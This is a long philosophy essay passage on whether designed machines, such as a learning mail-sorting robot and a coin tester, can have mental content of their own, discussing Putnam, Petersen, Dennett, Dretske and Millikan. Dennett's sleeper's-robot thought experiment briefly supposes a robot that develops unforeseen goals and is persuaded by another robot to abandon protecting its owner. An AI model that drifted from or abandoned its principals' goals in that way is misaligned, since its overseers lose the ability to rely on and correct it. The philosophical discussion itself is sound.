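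Putnam considers several arguments that the robot Oscar isn't conscious. One is that a robot only "plays" its behaviour, as a gramophone record plays music, so if we laugh at its jokes we are really appreciating the programmer's wit. Putnam replies that this leaves out robots that learn. Suppose Oscar starts out as helpless as a newborn baby, grows up among people and one day makes up a joke. The programmer invented something that could come to invent jokes, but she didn't invent that joke. Another argument is that a robot has no character of its own because someone could always reprogram it to behave in the opposite way. Putnam answers that a brain operation might do the same to a human being, and that if Oscar's psychology is like ours, people can reprogram him only to the extent that they could reprogram us.

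Putnam's most important reply is general. These arguments rely on the robot being an artifact whose designer chose its behaviour in advance. But it is only a contingent fact that human beings are not like that. If we found out that we were artifacts, and that our creators had anticipated everything we ever say, the arguments would imply that we are not conscious. Putnam rightly thinks this is absurd. Someone who made the discovery could hardly conclude that she had never had a thought, since making the discovery would itself involve having one.

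A defender of the argument about derived content has a reply that Putnam's opponents lacked. He can say that we would still be thinking, but that the content of our thoughts would come from our creators. In that case, something with derived content could have beliefs and desires, and step 5 would be false. Dennett says roughly this about actual human beings, with natural selection in place of the creators.

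Putnam finds the arguments that Oscar is conscious no better than the arguments against, and suggests that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until we do, the statement that Oscar is conscious is neither true nor false. Putnam would prefer to include them, since discriminating against beings with hard bodies seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. Rogers Albritton, commenting at the same symposium, thought him "too ready to give robots the vote", and doubted that the idea of a robot with a psychology exactly like ours was as clear as Putnam assumed.

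The decision Putnam describes is about how far our word "conscious" extends. It wouldn't change anything that goes on in Oscar, so even if Putnam is right about it, it doesn't make Oscar's mental states depend on other people. Putnam also imagines robots facing the same decision about robots that they have built themselves.

### People made to order

The discovery that we are all artifacts is far-fetched, but we can imagine a designed person without supposing anything strange about ourselves. Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* describes a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes people to order. When you press one button, the machine takes information about your DNA and a willing partner's, builds an embryo from scratch and grows it in an artificial uterus. The result is a baby exactly like one you might have had in the usual way. Other buttons let you change the design to produce a child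 who is immune to common diseases, dislikes tobacco or takes unusual pleasure in mathematics.

It would be very strange to say that this child could have beliefs only derivatively, through her parents' intentions. If she thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is wrong, whatever traits her parents chose for her. Even if they chose her taste for mathematics because they wanted an accountant in the family, her thoughts about prime numbers are still about prime numbers.

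Petersen, whose main interest is ethical, defends the controversial view that it need not be wrong to design people who love work we find unpleasant, such as laundry or looking after a sewage plant. On the point relevant here, he disagrees with Steve Torrance, who argued in 2007 that only organic creatures could have the ethical standing of persons. Petersen suspects Torrance's underlying reason is that a function isn't "original" to a thing if somebody else designed the thing to have it.

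One of Petersen's replies is that if God designed human beings, as traditional Christian creationism holds, then by this test none of us would be a person, and it would be odd if our personhood depended on creationism being false. The same reply works for mental content. Many people believe both that God made them and that they have thoughts of their own, and even people who think they are wrong about God don't accuse them of contradicting themselves.

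Petersen's further claim that our parents count as our "external makers" is less convincing. Parents bring a child into existence but ordinarily don't design her, so a defender who thinks design is the problem needn't worry about them. The Labrador retriever is a better example. Breeders deliberately produced dogs that enjoy fetching, but anyone who has thrown a stick for one can see that the dog itself wants to fetch.

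Finally, Petersen imagines that natural selection, over hundreds of millions of years, produces humans who don't enjoy tobacco and are born with strong desires to pursue art or science. The Person-o-Matic could make a molecular duplicate of one of them today. He argues that if the evolved person would be free, the duplicate must be too, since otherwise two identical people could differ in freedom just because they came into existence differently.

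The duplicate raises a harder problem about content than about freedom. On some theories, what a state is about depends on the history of the individual or its ancestors, and a newly made duplicate has no history. Someone who holds such a theory can say that she has no beliefs at first, though she seems to remember a childhood. This is hard to believe but consistent. It doesn't support the argument about artifacts, though, because she would lack beliefs for want of a history, whatever her makers intended. The same would be true of a duplicate that formed by accident in a swamp.

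The duplicate is a harder case for the version of the argument that starts from error. Premise D covers any state that has had no purpose except its makers' or users'. If we count the duplicate as a machine for this purpose, the premise covers her states on her first morning. If she takes a red cup for an apple that morning, the argument implies that she is mistaken only by the standard of whoever pressed the button. A defender has to accept this, find another source for the standard, or give up the idea that what a state is for settles when it is mistaken. The child from the engineered embryo doesn't force this choice, since she will spend years learning what cups and apples are.

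### Organisms and artifacts

The defender's best reply extends what he might say about the nervous system grown to sort mail. A child who grew from an engineered embryo is a human being, whatever anybody wanted her for, so she is not an artifact. Adam, if God made him, and the retriever are not artifacts either. All three are organisms that somebody made on purpose, so step 1, which is about artifacts, does not apply to them.

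Koslicki gives two examples, seedless grapes and chemical compounds that perhaps only a laboratory could produce. People make both intentionally and for a purpose, but both still seem to belong to natural kinds, as Juvshik's oak does.

But if the person who loves laundry has thoughts of her own, then people can design a being in detail, for their own purposes, and choose what it will want, without its states getting their content from its makers. So the defender can't argue that the mail sorter's states get their content from its makers just because people designed it or wanted it to do a job. The defender has to say that this happens because the mail sorter belongs to an artifact kind. But an artifact's kind doesn't settle its weight, and it isn't clear why it should settle what its states are about.

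An argument that an object has no mind because of its primary kind also risks being circular. Suppose we want to know whether a much more capable successor to the mail sorter is most fundamentally an artifact or a person whose body is an artifact. On Baker's view, the answer depends on whether it has a first-person perspective, so we would have to find out about its mind before we knew its primary kind.

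Some writers doubt that the difference between organisms and artifacts can matter this much. In her 2008 paper "The Shrinking Difference Between Artifacts and Natural Objects", Baker argued that dependence on minds doesn't mark a deep divide between the two. One of her examples is the bacterial battery, in which living microbes produce electricity. Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* adds cyborgs and other partly engineered creatures, and argues that they raise puzzles that people who insist on a sharp line can't solve. Borderline cases don't rule out a real difference, since day differs from night even though dusk falls between them. But they do give defenders of the distinction more reason to say which feature of organisms matters for content.

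Petersen discusses what "organic" might mean. If it means carbon-based, we need a reason to think that carbon is necessary, and people could build artifacts out of carbon compounds anyway. If it means able to organise and maintain itself, the definition doesn't rule out machines. Petersen's example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids stairs and looks for its power source, though this is a very thin sort of self-maintenance. If "organic" means having purposes that no designer supplied, then people made by God would not be organic, and the defender has made no progress.

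Putnam reports an argument of this general kind that Ziff made in conversation. Ziff argued that only living things can be conscious, and that we judge whether something is alive by its structure, not its behaviour. If you took apart what looked like a flower in your garden and found gears and vacuum tubes, you would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Putnam replies that plants don't do much, so we naturally go by their structure, but that behaviour and its organisation matter more when something seems to be an animal or a person. He adds that we can imagine a robot falling in love, which we couldn't do if "living robot" were a contradiction like "married bachelor".

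He then compares two androids, one made of soft, protoplasm-like stuff and the other of hardware. They have the same psychology, and their designers built them for the same purpose and programmed them to the same extent. On Ziff's account, we might have to say that the soft one is alive and conscious and the hard one is a mere machine. There may be some reason to say this, but it can't have anything to do with the makers' intentions, which were the same for both.

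## Dennett's reply that human content is derived too

Daniel Dennett thinks that we are in effect artifacts designed by natural selection. He accepts that a robot's content is derived, but holds that ours is derived in the same way. In his view nothing has original content, so he rejects step 5 of the argument, the claim that mental states have it.

Dennett's main statement of this position is *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. The chapter began with a remark Jerry Fodor made when he and other philosophers were discussing misrepresentation, the problem of how a state can be about one thing when something else has caused it. Dennett suggested starting with a very simple case, a vending machine that accepts a slug (a worthless metal disc) as a coin. Fodor immediately said the case was irrelevant, because "John Searle is right about one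 thing; he's right about artifacts like that." Fodor said that such things have only derived content.

Dennett came to think that this attitude separated two schools of philosophers who had never properly noticed their disagreement. He counts Fodor, Searle, Putnam, Saul Kripke, Tyler Burge and Fred Dretske among his opponents. Though they disagree about a great deal, he thinks they all credit people with a kind of content that a vending machine could not have. He argues against them by starting with the vending machine and moving to people by small steps.

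### A coin tester in Panama

Dennett retells the story in his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. An American soft-drink machine contains a device that enters an inner state, Q, when a quarter drops through the slot. Sometimes a slug triggers Q, and sometimes a good quarter doesn't. We call these mistakes, but physics explains them just as well as it explains the successes. The device counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-slugs, only because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters.

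Then someone installs the device in a machine in Panama. Dennett had it on good authority that American mints had struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so that standard vending machines responded to both coins in the same way. The device works exactly as before, but now Q is correct when a quarter-balboa causes it, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

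We can't determine when the meaning of Q changed by examining the inside of the device, since it might be physically identical to one that the Panamanian government had ordered specially. Dennett also imagines that the device has a counter, which stood at 1,435,792 after ten years of American service and which nobody reset. The first quarter-balboa raises the count by one, but it's hard to see why that should make accepting the coin a mistake. In his view, whether it is a mistake depends on whether anyone selected the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If its new owners did, it is right the first time. If it got to Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though it may gradually become a quarter-balboa detector as people come to rely on it.

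People might come to rely on it without ever forming a definite intention. Dennett thinks this is a problem for Searle, whom he reads as saying that creators give artifacts their functions through special mental acts. That reading is only partly fair, because Searle lets users assign functions too. Apart from that, Searle's side can accept the whole story. Q is in the same position as the mail sorter's state R.

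Dennett's next example is the frog, whose visual system responds to small moving dark spots, as Jerome Lettvin and colleagues showed in 1959. In the wild these spots are usually flies, and the response triggers the tongue. Dennett imagines that zookeepers rescue the last frogs of some species and feed them by launching pellets past them. Eventually none of the frogs has ever seen a fly, and those better at detecting pellets leave more descendants. The state that once meant "fly" will come to mean something like "pellet", but Dennett thinks it is a mistake to ask exactly when.

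Finally, he moves a person, in a version of Putnam's "Twin Earth" story. While you are asleep, someone takes you to a planet that has no horses but has lookalikes called "schmorses". You wake up, see one gallop by and think "A horse!" Putnam and others say that you are wrong, though a native who thought the same words would be right. Dennett replies that this depends on what you meant by "horse" before you left. If you never thought about biological species, perhaps nothing settled whether your concept covered only the species or anything that looked like a horse. Similarly, people who had only ever seen Siamese cats might have had a word for cats without anything settling whether it applied to other breeds. Dennett concludes that human meanings are "just as derived" as those of coin testers and frogs, because our states also get their meanings from their functions, and when function leaves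 a question open, no further fact settles it.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because whether content is derived is a different question from whether it is definite. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, notes that Dennett calls our content derivative and "hence" potentially indeterminate, and can't see what justifies the "hence". The "7" on a scoreboard has entirely derived content that is perfectly definite. It's no easier to argue from indeterminate content to derived content. Your thought about cats might leave open whether some breeds count, without it being up to anyone else to decide. Twin Earth may be a good reason to doubt that our thoughts have perfectly sharp content, but it doesn't show that they get their content from something else.

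### The sleeper's robot

In Dennett's other, more direct thought experiment, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to be frozen until 2401. You can't count on your distant descendants to look after you. A fixed installation might be in the way of a future motorway, so you build a giant robot, put your capsule inside it and go to sleep. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger without your help. Other sleepers' robots compete for the same resources, so yours has to work out when to cooperate and which robots are trying to exploit it. It often has to decide quickly and take risks.

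Over four centuries, the robot will acquire subsidiary goals that you could not have predicted. Some of its projects may last a hundred years and turn out badly. Another robot might even persuade it to give up protecting you. All its preferences derive from the ones you gave it, but they may no longer benefit you.

If artifacts can have only derived content, then even at this point the robot's states are about things only because of your purposes. Dennett calls this "client centrism" and thinks that anyone who accepts it about the robot must also accept it about people. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. The robot exists because you wanted to reach 2401, and you exist, in much the same sense, because bodies like yours helped genes to replicate. The reasoning that makes the robot's content derive from you would therefore also make your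 content derive from your genes.

Dennett offers a choice between accepting this and admitting that a sophisticated enough robot could have "real intentionality". In the 1995 book he recommends admitting it. The robot's content would still be derived, because he doesn't use "real" to mean "original". In a passage from 1987 that Nanay quotes, Dennett says that our own content is real and that it is derived from natural selection. A shopping list in your head, he says, has no more intrinsic content than one on paper. So he agrees with Searle and Fodor that artifacts have only derived content, but he thinks that all content is derived and that derived content is enough for thinking. He adds that we can go beyond our genes, using experience and culture to build an almost entirely independent source of meaning.

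The robot is a much better example than the coin tester. Suppose it abandons its mission and heads for a valley where it expects to find a river, but the river has dried up. It's hard to explain the robot's mistake by appealing to your wishes, since you would have preferred it not to go to the valley at all. A defender of the argument can say that the robot's new goals still descend from yours. But our own desires descend from ones that helped our ancestors reproduce, and few people would conclude that our mistakes about rivers are mistakes only by the standard of what spreads our genes.

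This may be more of a problem for step 3 than for step 5. According to step 3, a state whose function other people assigned has its content only through those people. The robot seems to show that a machine could start with purposes somebody gave it and end up right or wrong by a standard that isn't theirs. Dennett would still call the robot's content derived, but it would no longer be derived in a way that kept the robot from having beliefs.

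### Whether natural selection has any content to pass on

Fodor mocked the idea that organisms are artifacts. Teddy bears are artificial, he wrote, but on Dennett's view real bears are artificial too, because we stuff the one and Mother Nature stuffs the other. The joke points to a serious objection. The word "milk" on a shopping list gets its content from a shopper who can already think about milk. But genes can't think about anything and natural selection has no intentions, so there seems to be nothing for our content to come from.

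Dennett was surprised that so many philosophers dismissed his idea. In a 1994 postscript to the paper, he says nobody disputes that our bodies are products of a design process that tracks, in the first instance, the "interests" of genes. He blamed the reaction on a naive anti-Darwinism in the humanities, and decided to write *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* to correct it. But you can accept the biology and still reject his conclusion. The same process produced the roots of an oak, and we don't usually infer that the roots are about anything. Dennett's critics can object to treating a history of selection as a source of content, and the postscript does not defend that step.

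He has a better answer in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), a reply to Bennett and another critic, Jon Ringen. He concedes that selection has no foresight and can only filter the variations that turn up. But he thinks human designers differ from it only in degree. Some engineers are "doltish and habit-bound" and will adopt a solution if it happens to occur to them, while others have brilliant insights. McCarthy's letter to Dennett about the paper also observed that objects that arose neither by design nor by natural selection almost never have a non-trivial interpretation in terms of beliefs and desires. This seems true, and it suggests that selection and engineering have something important in common.

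The similarity between natural selection and an engineer doesn't answer the objection. Even the least intelligent engineer at the vending machine company knows what a quarter is and wants the machine to accept quarters, so the state Q can get its content from him. Natural selection has no concept of a fly, so it can't give a state content in the same way.

Dennett might reply that we are entitled to talk about Mother Nature's purposes if doing so makes sense of the facts, and that we have no deeper reason to talk about the engineer's. He calls this kind of interpretation the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Ruth Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, says that Dennett takes this stance to be more basic than the "design stance", which interprets things by what they are designed to do, so in his view there is always some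 freedom in how we interpret nature's purposes. Millikan also thinks natural selection matters for understanding the mind, but her theory of meaning is different. You can believe that selection gives inner states their functions without believing that Mother Nature has a mind to read. If so, our content has a long history, but it doesn't come from anyone's intentions or interpretation, so by the usual definition it is original.

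Dennett's reply also faces a problem about the genes, which he calls the "Unmeant Meaners". If genes mean something, and nothing else gave them their meaning, then they have original content, and he is wrong to deny that anything has it. If they don't mean anything, our content can't come from theirs. I expect he would answer that meaning builds up gradually from processes that have none, and that looking for the first thing to have it is like looking for the first member of a species. This is a sensible view of evolution, but if content can build up from things without it, it doesn't have to come from anything that already has it, and people who believe in original content needn't claim more than that.

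Dennett had other critics, including Newton in 1992 and Davies in 1995. Beisecker argued in 2002 that original content, once properly clarified, is not nearly the myth that Dennett makes it out to be. The paper's subtitle, "In defense of a 'Myth'", alludes to Dennett's paper "The Myth of Original Intentionality".

Stevan Harnad reports in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* that Fodor later took the more extreme position that only minds can select, and that Darwin's comparison of natural selection with animal breeding was therefore misleading. Dennett's critics can reject this view, agree that hearts were selected for pumping blood, and still deny that natural selection had any content to pass on.

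### Error without a designer

Bennett agrees with Dennett that you can't tell what an animal believes by looking only at what is inside it, because its relations to its surroundings matter too. But he doesn't accept that the content of its beliefs must come from the purposes of something else. People explained one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution.

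His example is an animal that snaps at flies and occasionally at bits of bark blown past by the wind. It may be mistaking the bark for a fly, or just correctly taking each one to be small and dark. To decide between these, Dennett would ask why natural selection favoured this behaviour. Bennett suggests looking at the animal's other behaviour. If it also catches flies in several other ways, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it wants flies and was wrong about the bark.

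Bennett thinks the coin tester is a poor model for this. Facts about selection concern an animal's origins, whereas Q can change its meaning during the machine's lifetime because that meaning depends on what the owners want now. The device is also so simple that we can say it never makes errors without having to say the same about dogs. Unlike a thermostat, which does something to bring about the temperature it is set for, it doesn't even have a goal, since nothing it does brings coins into the slot.

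Dennett replied that he had deliberately chosen a very simple device so that nobody would dispute where its standard of error came from. He challenged his opponents to say what more complicated cases have that lets us determine what counts as an error in some other way, and he didn't think Bennett had done so. But the fly-catching animal seems to meet that challenge, as does the version of the mail sorter that uses a camera to check for false alarms.

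Dennett also objects that what one theorist sees as a single goal, another may see as a list of separate reflexes. This is a fair worry about how varied behaviour must be before we can credit something with a goal, but it doesn't show that we need to appeal to natural selection to identify the goal.

If Bennett is right, human beliefs don't get their content from selection, and Dennett's case against step 5 fails. But it doesn't follow that artifacts can have only derived content. Bennett says his condition concerns the complexity of behaviour and has nothing to do with whether something is an animal or an artifact. A machine that pursued a goal in enough different ways, and sometimes missed it, could meet the condition.

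### Whether selection explains our traits

Nanay objects that if our content is derived from natural selection, as Dennett claims, then selection must at least help to explain why we have it. Elliott Sober argues that selection can't explain why an organism has the traits it has, because selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring. A mutation gives one of them a useful trait, and the other dies for lack of it. The survivor has a daughter, who inherits the trait. On Sober's view, she has it because her mother had the mutation and passed it on, and her uncle's death doesn't help to explain it.

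Karen Neander replies that selection can explain traits when changes accumulate over generations. When an eye evolves in many small steps, for example, selection spreads each improvement through the population, so the next mutation could build on it in more animals. Nanay himself has argued elsewhere that cumulative selection can explain traits when resources are limited. So he says only that Dennett relies on a very controversial claim, not that Sober's argument refutes Dennett.

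He has another argument, which he thinks works even if Neander is right. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it, but it would be odd to call its colour derived. If a computer's content is derived, its programmer's work must be enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. Design can explain this for a corkscrew, which has the function of opening bottles because somebody designed it, or corkscrews of its type, to open them. Your heart is different because selection worked on your ancestors' hearts, which can explain your heart's function only if yours is the same type of thing as theirs. So we need to know what makes something a heart.

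We can't define a heart as whatever has the function of pumping blood, because its function is what we were trying to explain. We can't define it by shape either, since a fish's heart looks different from a crocodile's, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent alone isn't enough, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, and a wing isn't a foreleg. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because we would say that the eagle's eyes are the same type of thing as the ancient amphibian's. Nanay says the difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same thing, but came to favour forelimbs for something new. So how far back we can go depends on what the trait was selected for. He identifies this with the trait's function, so the explanation is circular again.

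I'm not convinced it is circular. We can say what selection favoured in the eagle's ancestors without first saying what this eagle's wing is for. Then we can say that the wing is for flying because it descends from forelimbs that selection most recently favoured for flying. Nanay's argument also isn't specific to minds. If it works, it is equally a problem for anyone who thinks natural selection explains why hearts are for pumping blood.

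Nanay concludes that a computer's content is derived in a way that ours isn't. But this assumes that the programmer's design is enough to explain the content of the computer's states, which is doubtful if the computer has learned most of what it can do. Nanay himself points out that the case for saying computers' content isn't derived at all is more promising for systems that acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines. He also says that his argument doesn't show that computers can't think, or even that their content is different from ours.

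### Experience as the source of content

Some philosophers think that original content comes from conscious experience. When you see a red cup on a table, things look a certain way to you, and your experience is accurate only if they are that way. On this view, the experience has its content without anyone interpreting it, and would have the same content whether you had evolved, been made in a factory or formed by accident in a swamp.

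This easily explains why the newly made duplicate is wrong when she takes a red cup for an apple on her first morning. The cup isn't the way it seems to her. The explanation doesn't depend on what her makers wanted, and it lets her have beliefs even though she has no history. Searle holds a related view in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, that a state can have content of its own only if it is conscious or could become conscious.

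Dennett thinks this is backwards. In an overview of his work in philosophy, he treats content as more fundamental than consciousness, so a theory of consciousness has to build on a theory of content. There are other reasons for doubt. You believe that seven is prime even in dreamless sleep, and it isn't obvious that the belief has any particular feel when you are awake. Horses and schmorses look exactly alike, so if your thought is about horses and not schmorses, their appearance can't fully explain why.

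Defenders of the view could answer that beliefs we aren't currently thinking about get their content from the conscious thoughts they would produce, and that a thinker's surroundings also contribute to content. Neither answer seems hopeless, but the view explains how a cup looks more convincingly than it explains the content of a belief about prime numbers.

If this view is right, then at least some mental states have original content, and Dennett is wrong to deny it. But this does little to support the argument about artifacts. A machine with no experiences would lack original content because it wasn't conscious, whatever its makers intended, and a machine with experiences would have original content even if its engineers had planned every detail.

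### What difference a designer could still make

If Dennett's argument fails and our thoughts do have original content, there is still one clear difference between the mail sorter and us. Its engineers had something in mind for R, and we could ask them what it was. Dennett himself says that when we try to read Mother Nature's mind, there is no text to interpret. So a machine's designers give it an outside standard of success that natural selection doesn't give us, except in the extended sense in which Dennett thinks nature has purposes.

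But something judged by an outside standard can also have a standard of its own, as with the child whose parents wanted an accountant. The sleeper's robot can let its owner down by abandoning the capsule, and can separately be wrong about the river. To show that a machine has no beliefs, you would have to show not just that it had a designer, but that its makers' or users' standard is the only one that applies to it, as seems to be true of the coin tester.

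Late in his career, Dennett came to think there might be another important difference between minds and most machines. *Desire homuncularism* describes his 2017 suggestion that a genuine mind has to consist of parts that themselves have simpler forms of caring and agency. A living cell has to keep itself alive, while nothing is at stake for a component in the coin tester. If he was right, the coin tester cannot have a mind, and perhaps neither can any machine made of similar components. But if engineers managed to build a robot out of parts that did care about something, this objection would not apply to it, even though they had designed it.

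## Functions an artifact could gain from learning or self-maintenance

Step 3 of the argument concerns states whose functions other people assigned. It is plausible for machines as simple as the coin tester, which has no standard of success apart from its owners' wishes. But hearts have a function that nobody assigned, and so does a burnt child's memory of a stove. If a machine's states could get functions in a similar way, step 3 would not apply to them, and neither would premise D of the argument from error, which is also limited to assigned functions.

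### Content from functions

Many philosophers think that what a mental state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, a view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. They generally use "function" as biologists do when they say that the pineal gland's function is to release melatonin. They mean what a thing was selected for, by natural selection or some other natural process. Learning is an obvious candidate for another such process, since it also tends to keep what works.

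David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. The leopard call makes them run into trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. A call's meaning depends on when the hearers' response would help them survive. Running up a tree is a good response to a leopard, so the first call means that there is a leopard. If a monkey gives that call when it sees a harmless antelope, the call is false without any interpreter having to decide that it is.

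A defender of the argument from error can accept most of this, since he already thinks that a state's function determines when it is mistaken. These theories add that the function need not depend on anyone's intentions.

### Dretske on dogs and doorbells

Fred Dretske tried to explain how a physical thing could have original content. He started with natural signs, such as smoke indicating fire. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, one thing indicates another only if, under certain fixed background conditions, it never occurs without the other. An indicator in this strict sense can't be wrong, but a fuel gauge can, because it has the *function* of indicating how much petrol there is and may fail to perform it. Since we gave the gauge that function, Dretske needed a different example, a state that acquired such a function without our help. He thought that learning could produce one.

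Suppose nobody in a house ever touches the dog's lead except to take the dog for a walk. The sound of the lead puts the dog into an inner state that indicates, in that house, that a walk is coming. At first the state has little effect, but running to the door at that moment is rewarded, and the dog's brain changes until the state makes the dog run there. The state has gained control over the dog's behaviour because it indicated a walk, and Dretske holds that indicating a walk is now its function. If somebody later rattles the lead while tidying the hall, the dog wrongly takes it that a walk is coming.

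Dretske had taken a stricter view of dogs a few years earlier, in "Machines and the Mental", his 1985 address to the American Philosophical Association. Beckermann discusses the address in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*. Dretske's example is a police dog trained to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in luggage. He accepts that a state of the dog's brain means that marijuana is present, and that this state causes the wagging. But he denies that the dog believes there is marijuana in the bag, because "it isn't this content that wags the tail". When Dretske himself smells marijuana and wags his finger, he argues, the meaning of his inner state helps explain the movement. He thinks machines are like the dog in this respect.

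Dretske uses a doorbell to show how a meaning could have effects. People have found that it rings when somebody is at the door, and exposure to this correlation has changed how their brains respond to the sound. Beckermann says the same is true of a dog, Hasso, who has learned that a bell means food in the kitchen. But he objects that Hasso runs because he associates the bell with food, not because of what the bell means. If Hasso's owner decides to ring it only when it is raining, the bell has a new meaning, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen.

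The comparison with Hasso damages the 1985 address, and the police dog had also been trained. The other objection does less harm to the later theory, on which Hasso runs at the sound of the bell today because the bell *used to* go with food. The theory can also allow for the rainy days when he runs and finds an empty bowl, since it was meant to explain how an animal can be wrong.

Lynne Rudder Baker raised a different objection, that Dretske's theory is circular. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, defends Dretske with the notion of a "standby function". The worry is that if a state has content only once it controls behaviour, its content can't explain how it came to control behaviour. Dretske can say that the state already indicated something before it controlled anything. This avoids the circle only by using indication as the explanation,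 and indication isn't yet content because it can't be false.

Dretske applied his approach to machines in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993). In his reply, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), Paul McNamara questions Dretske's assumption that a state can govern behaviour through its content only if the system acquired that state by interacting with its surroundings. An ordinary thermostat fails this test. Its metal strip controls the heating because it indicates the temperature, but it was an engineer who noticed this and connected the strip to the heating. A machine that made such connections for itself might pass.

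### Millikan's derived functions

Ruth Millikan's theory leaves more room for artifacts to gain functions. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she says roughly that a thing has a "proper function" if earlier things of its kind had a certain effect and this helps to explain why it exists. Hearts are for pumping blood because ancestral hearts pumped it. But this definition doesn't cover anything new. When a chameleon sits on a surface that no chameleon has sat on before, its skin may take on a pattern that has never existed. The pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon on that surface. It gets this function from the mechanism that produced it, whose function is to match the skin to whatever is underneath.

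Millikan calls this a *derived* proper function, which is different from derived content. A belief that nobody has had before gets some of its functions this way, from the parts of the brain that form beliefs. A new kind of tool gets its function from its inventor's intention, which has functions of its own. In her view, it is normal for a function to come from a producer, and such a function is no less real than any other.

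This removes only one reason for thinking that a machine's states must be second-rate. If R has the function of flagging full bins only because the engineers intended it to, that function is real, but R's content is still derived in this report's sense. Millikan's theory is more useful because it also allows a thing to have functions from several sources, so a learning process could give R a different function from the one the engineers intended.

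### What R means after training

Suppose the engineers give the mail sorter a new controller that can learn. They keep the inner state R and its label, "bin full", but let R's connections to the sensors and the arm change. One sensor measures the motor's temperature. A training program tracks lost sorting time and strengthens the connections that reduce it. After some months, R occurs in 95% of cases where the motor is overheated but in only 10% of cases where a bin is full, and it now slows the arm instead of sending the robot to fetch anything.

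These figures don't show that R now means "motor overheated", because they give how often R occurs when the motor is hot, not how often the motor is hot when R occurs. Suppose that, in 10,000 minutes of work, the motor is too hot for 100 minutes and some bin is full for 1,000. Suppose also, for simplicity, that these never happen together and that nothing else causes R. Then R occurs in 95 of the hot minutes and 100 of the full-bin minutes, so when R occurs, a full bin is slightly more likely than a hot motor.

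R's function depends on why the training connected it to the arm. Suppose that an overheated motor cuts out and stops the sorting for twenty minutes unless the arm slows down, and that each slowdown loses one minute of sorting. Slowing down whenever R occurs saves 95 × 20 = 1,900 minutes and loses 195, a net gain of 1,705. The same habit would lose 100 minutes without the hot minutes and gain 1,805 without the full-bin minutes. So the connection exists because of the overheated motors, and the false alarms from full bins didn't prevent it because each one lost only a minute.

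This is a good reason to say that R has acquired the function of indicating an overheated motor, even though it is wrong more often than right. Similarly, a rabbit's alarm can still be about foxes even if the rabbit bolts at every shadow and there is usually no fox.

Dretske's strict notion of indication doesn't fit the example, since R often occurs when the motor is cool. We could repair this by supposing that somebody always emptied the bins before they filled during training, so that R occurred only when the motor was hot. But a full bin would still have caused R, so a critic can say that R indicated "hot motor or full bin" all along. The best answer is that R causes a slowdown, which helps when the motor is hot but is useless when a bin is full. Millikan similarly looks at the part of the system that uses a state and asks what has to be true for that part to do its job.

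| Where the standard comes from | What R means | R occurs with a full bin and a cool motor | R occurs with empty bins and a hot motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label in the manual | "Bin full" | Correct | Mistaken |
| The history of learning | "Motor overheated" | Mistaken | Correct |
| Present use | "Motor overheated" | Mistaken | Correct |

Present use is the less certain of the last two. R only slows the arm, so it might be more like an order to slow down than a report about the motor, and an order can be pointless but not false. Use and history can also support different readings of R. Suppose the sorter moves to an unheated shed where the motor never gets hot. R now occurs only when a bin is full, and the slower arm happens to give a clerk time to empty it. Judged by its history, R is now wrong every time, but its present use suggests that it means "bin full". If the training program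 is still running and the delay saves sorting time, R will gradually acquire a new history, as the state of Dennett's pellet-eating frogs did. If the program is off, only the clerk's convenience favours the new reading, and R's function looks like an assigned one again.

R's content is still not very precise. Stephen Stich objected that Dretske's functions don't settle content finely enough, and the training may not distinguish "the motor is too hot" from "the sensor on the motor reads high". If the robot also checked the motor in several other ways, we would have more reason to prefer the first. But if some vagueness remained, it wouldn't follow that the engineers had the authority to resolve it by specifying R's content in a manual.

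### The engineers chose the goal

A defender of the argument will say that R's new function is assigned after all. The engineers wrote the training program and decided that lost sorting time would count as failure. R has the function of detecting hot motors only because detecting them serves a goal the engineers chose.

We can test this by keeping the robot and its training the same and changing what the engineers wanted. They might have cared only about getting data for a paper on machine learning, not about the mail. R would still slow the arm because doing so had saved time when the motor was hot. In the example, the engineers even wanted R to mean "bin full" and said so in the manual, but it made no difference. A change in the engineers' purpose was enough to change which of the original sorter's states counted as mistakes, but with this robot they would have to change the training.

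Steven Horst's *Symbols, Computation* (1996) distinguishes between content that is caused by something else that has content and content that conceptually depends on it. The engineers' goal is only part of the causal explanation of what R means.

The defender might appeal to *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009), which argues that an artifact has a function only relative to a "use plan", a series of actions that somebody has worked out for achieving a goal and passed on to other people. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in another. On this theory, detecting heat is not a function of R, because no plan for the sorter mentions using R that way. The engineers may not even know that R detects heat. But the theory is meant to explain how people use and design things. A machine's parts might also have functions that matter to nobody's plans, just as a guard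 dog's liver has a function that isn't part of its owner's plan for the dog.

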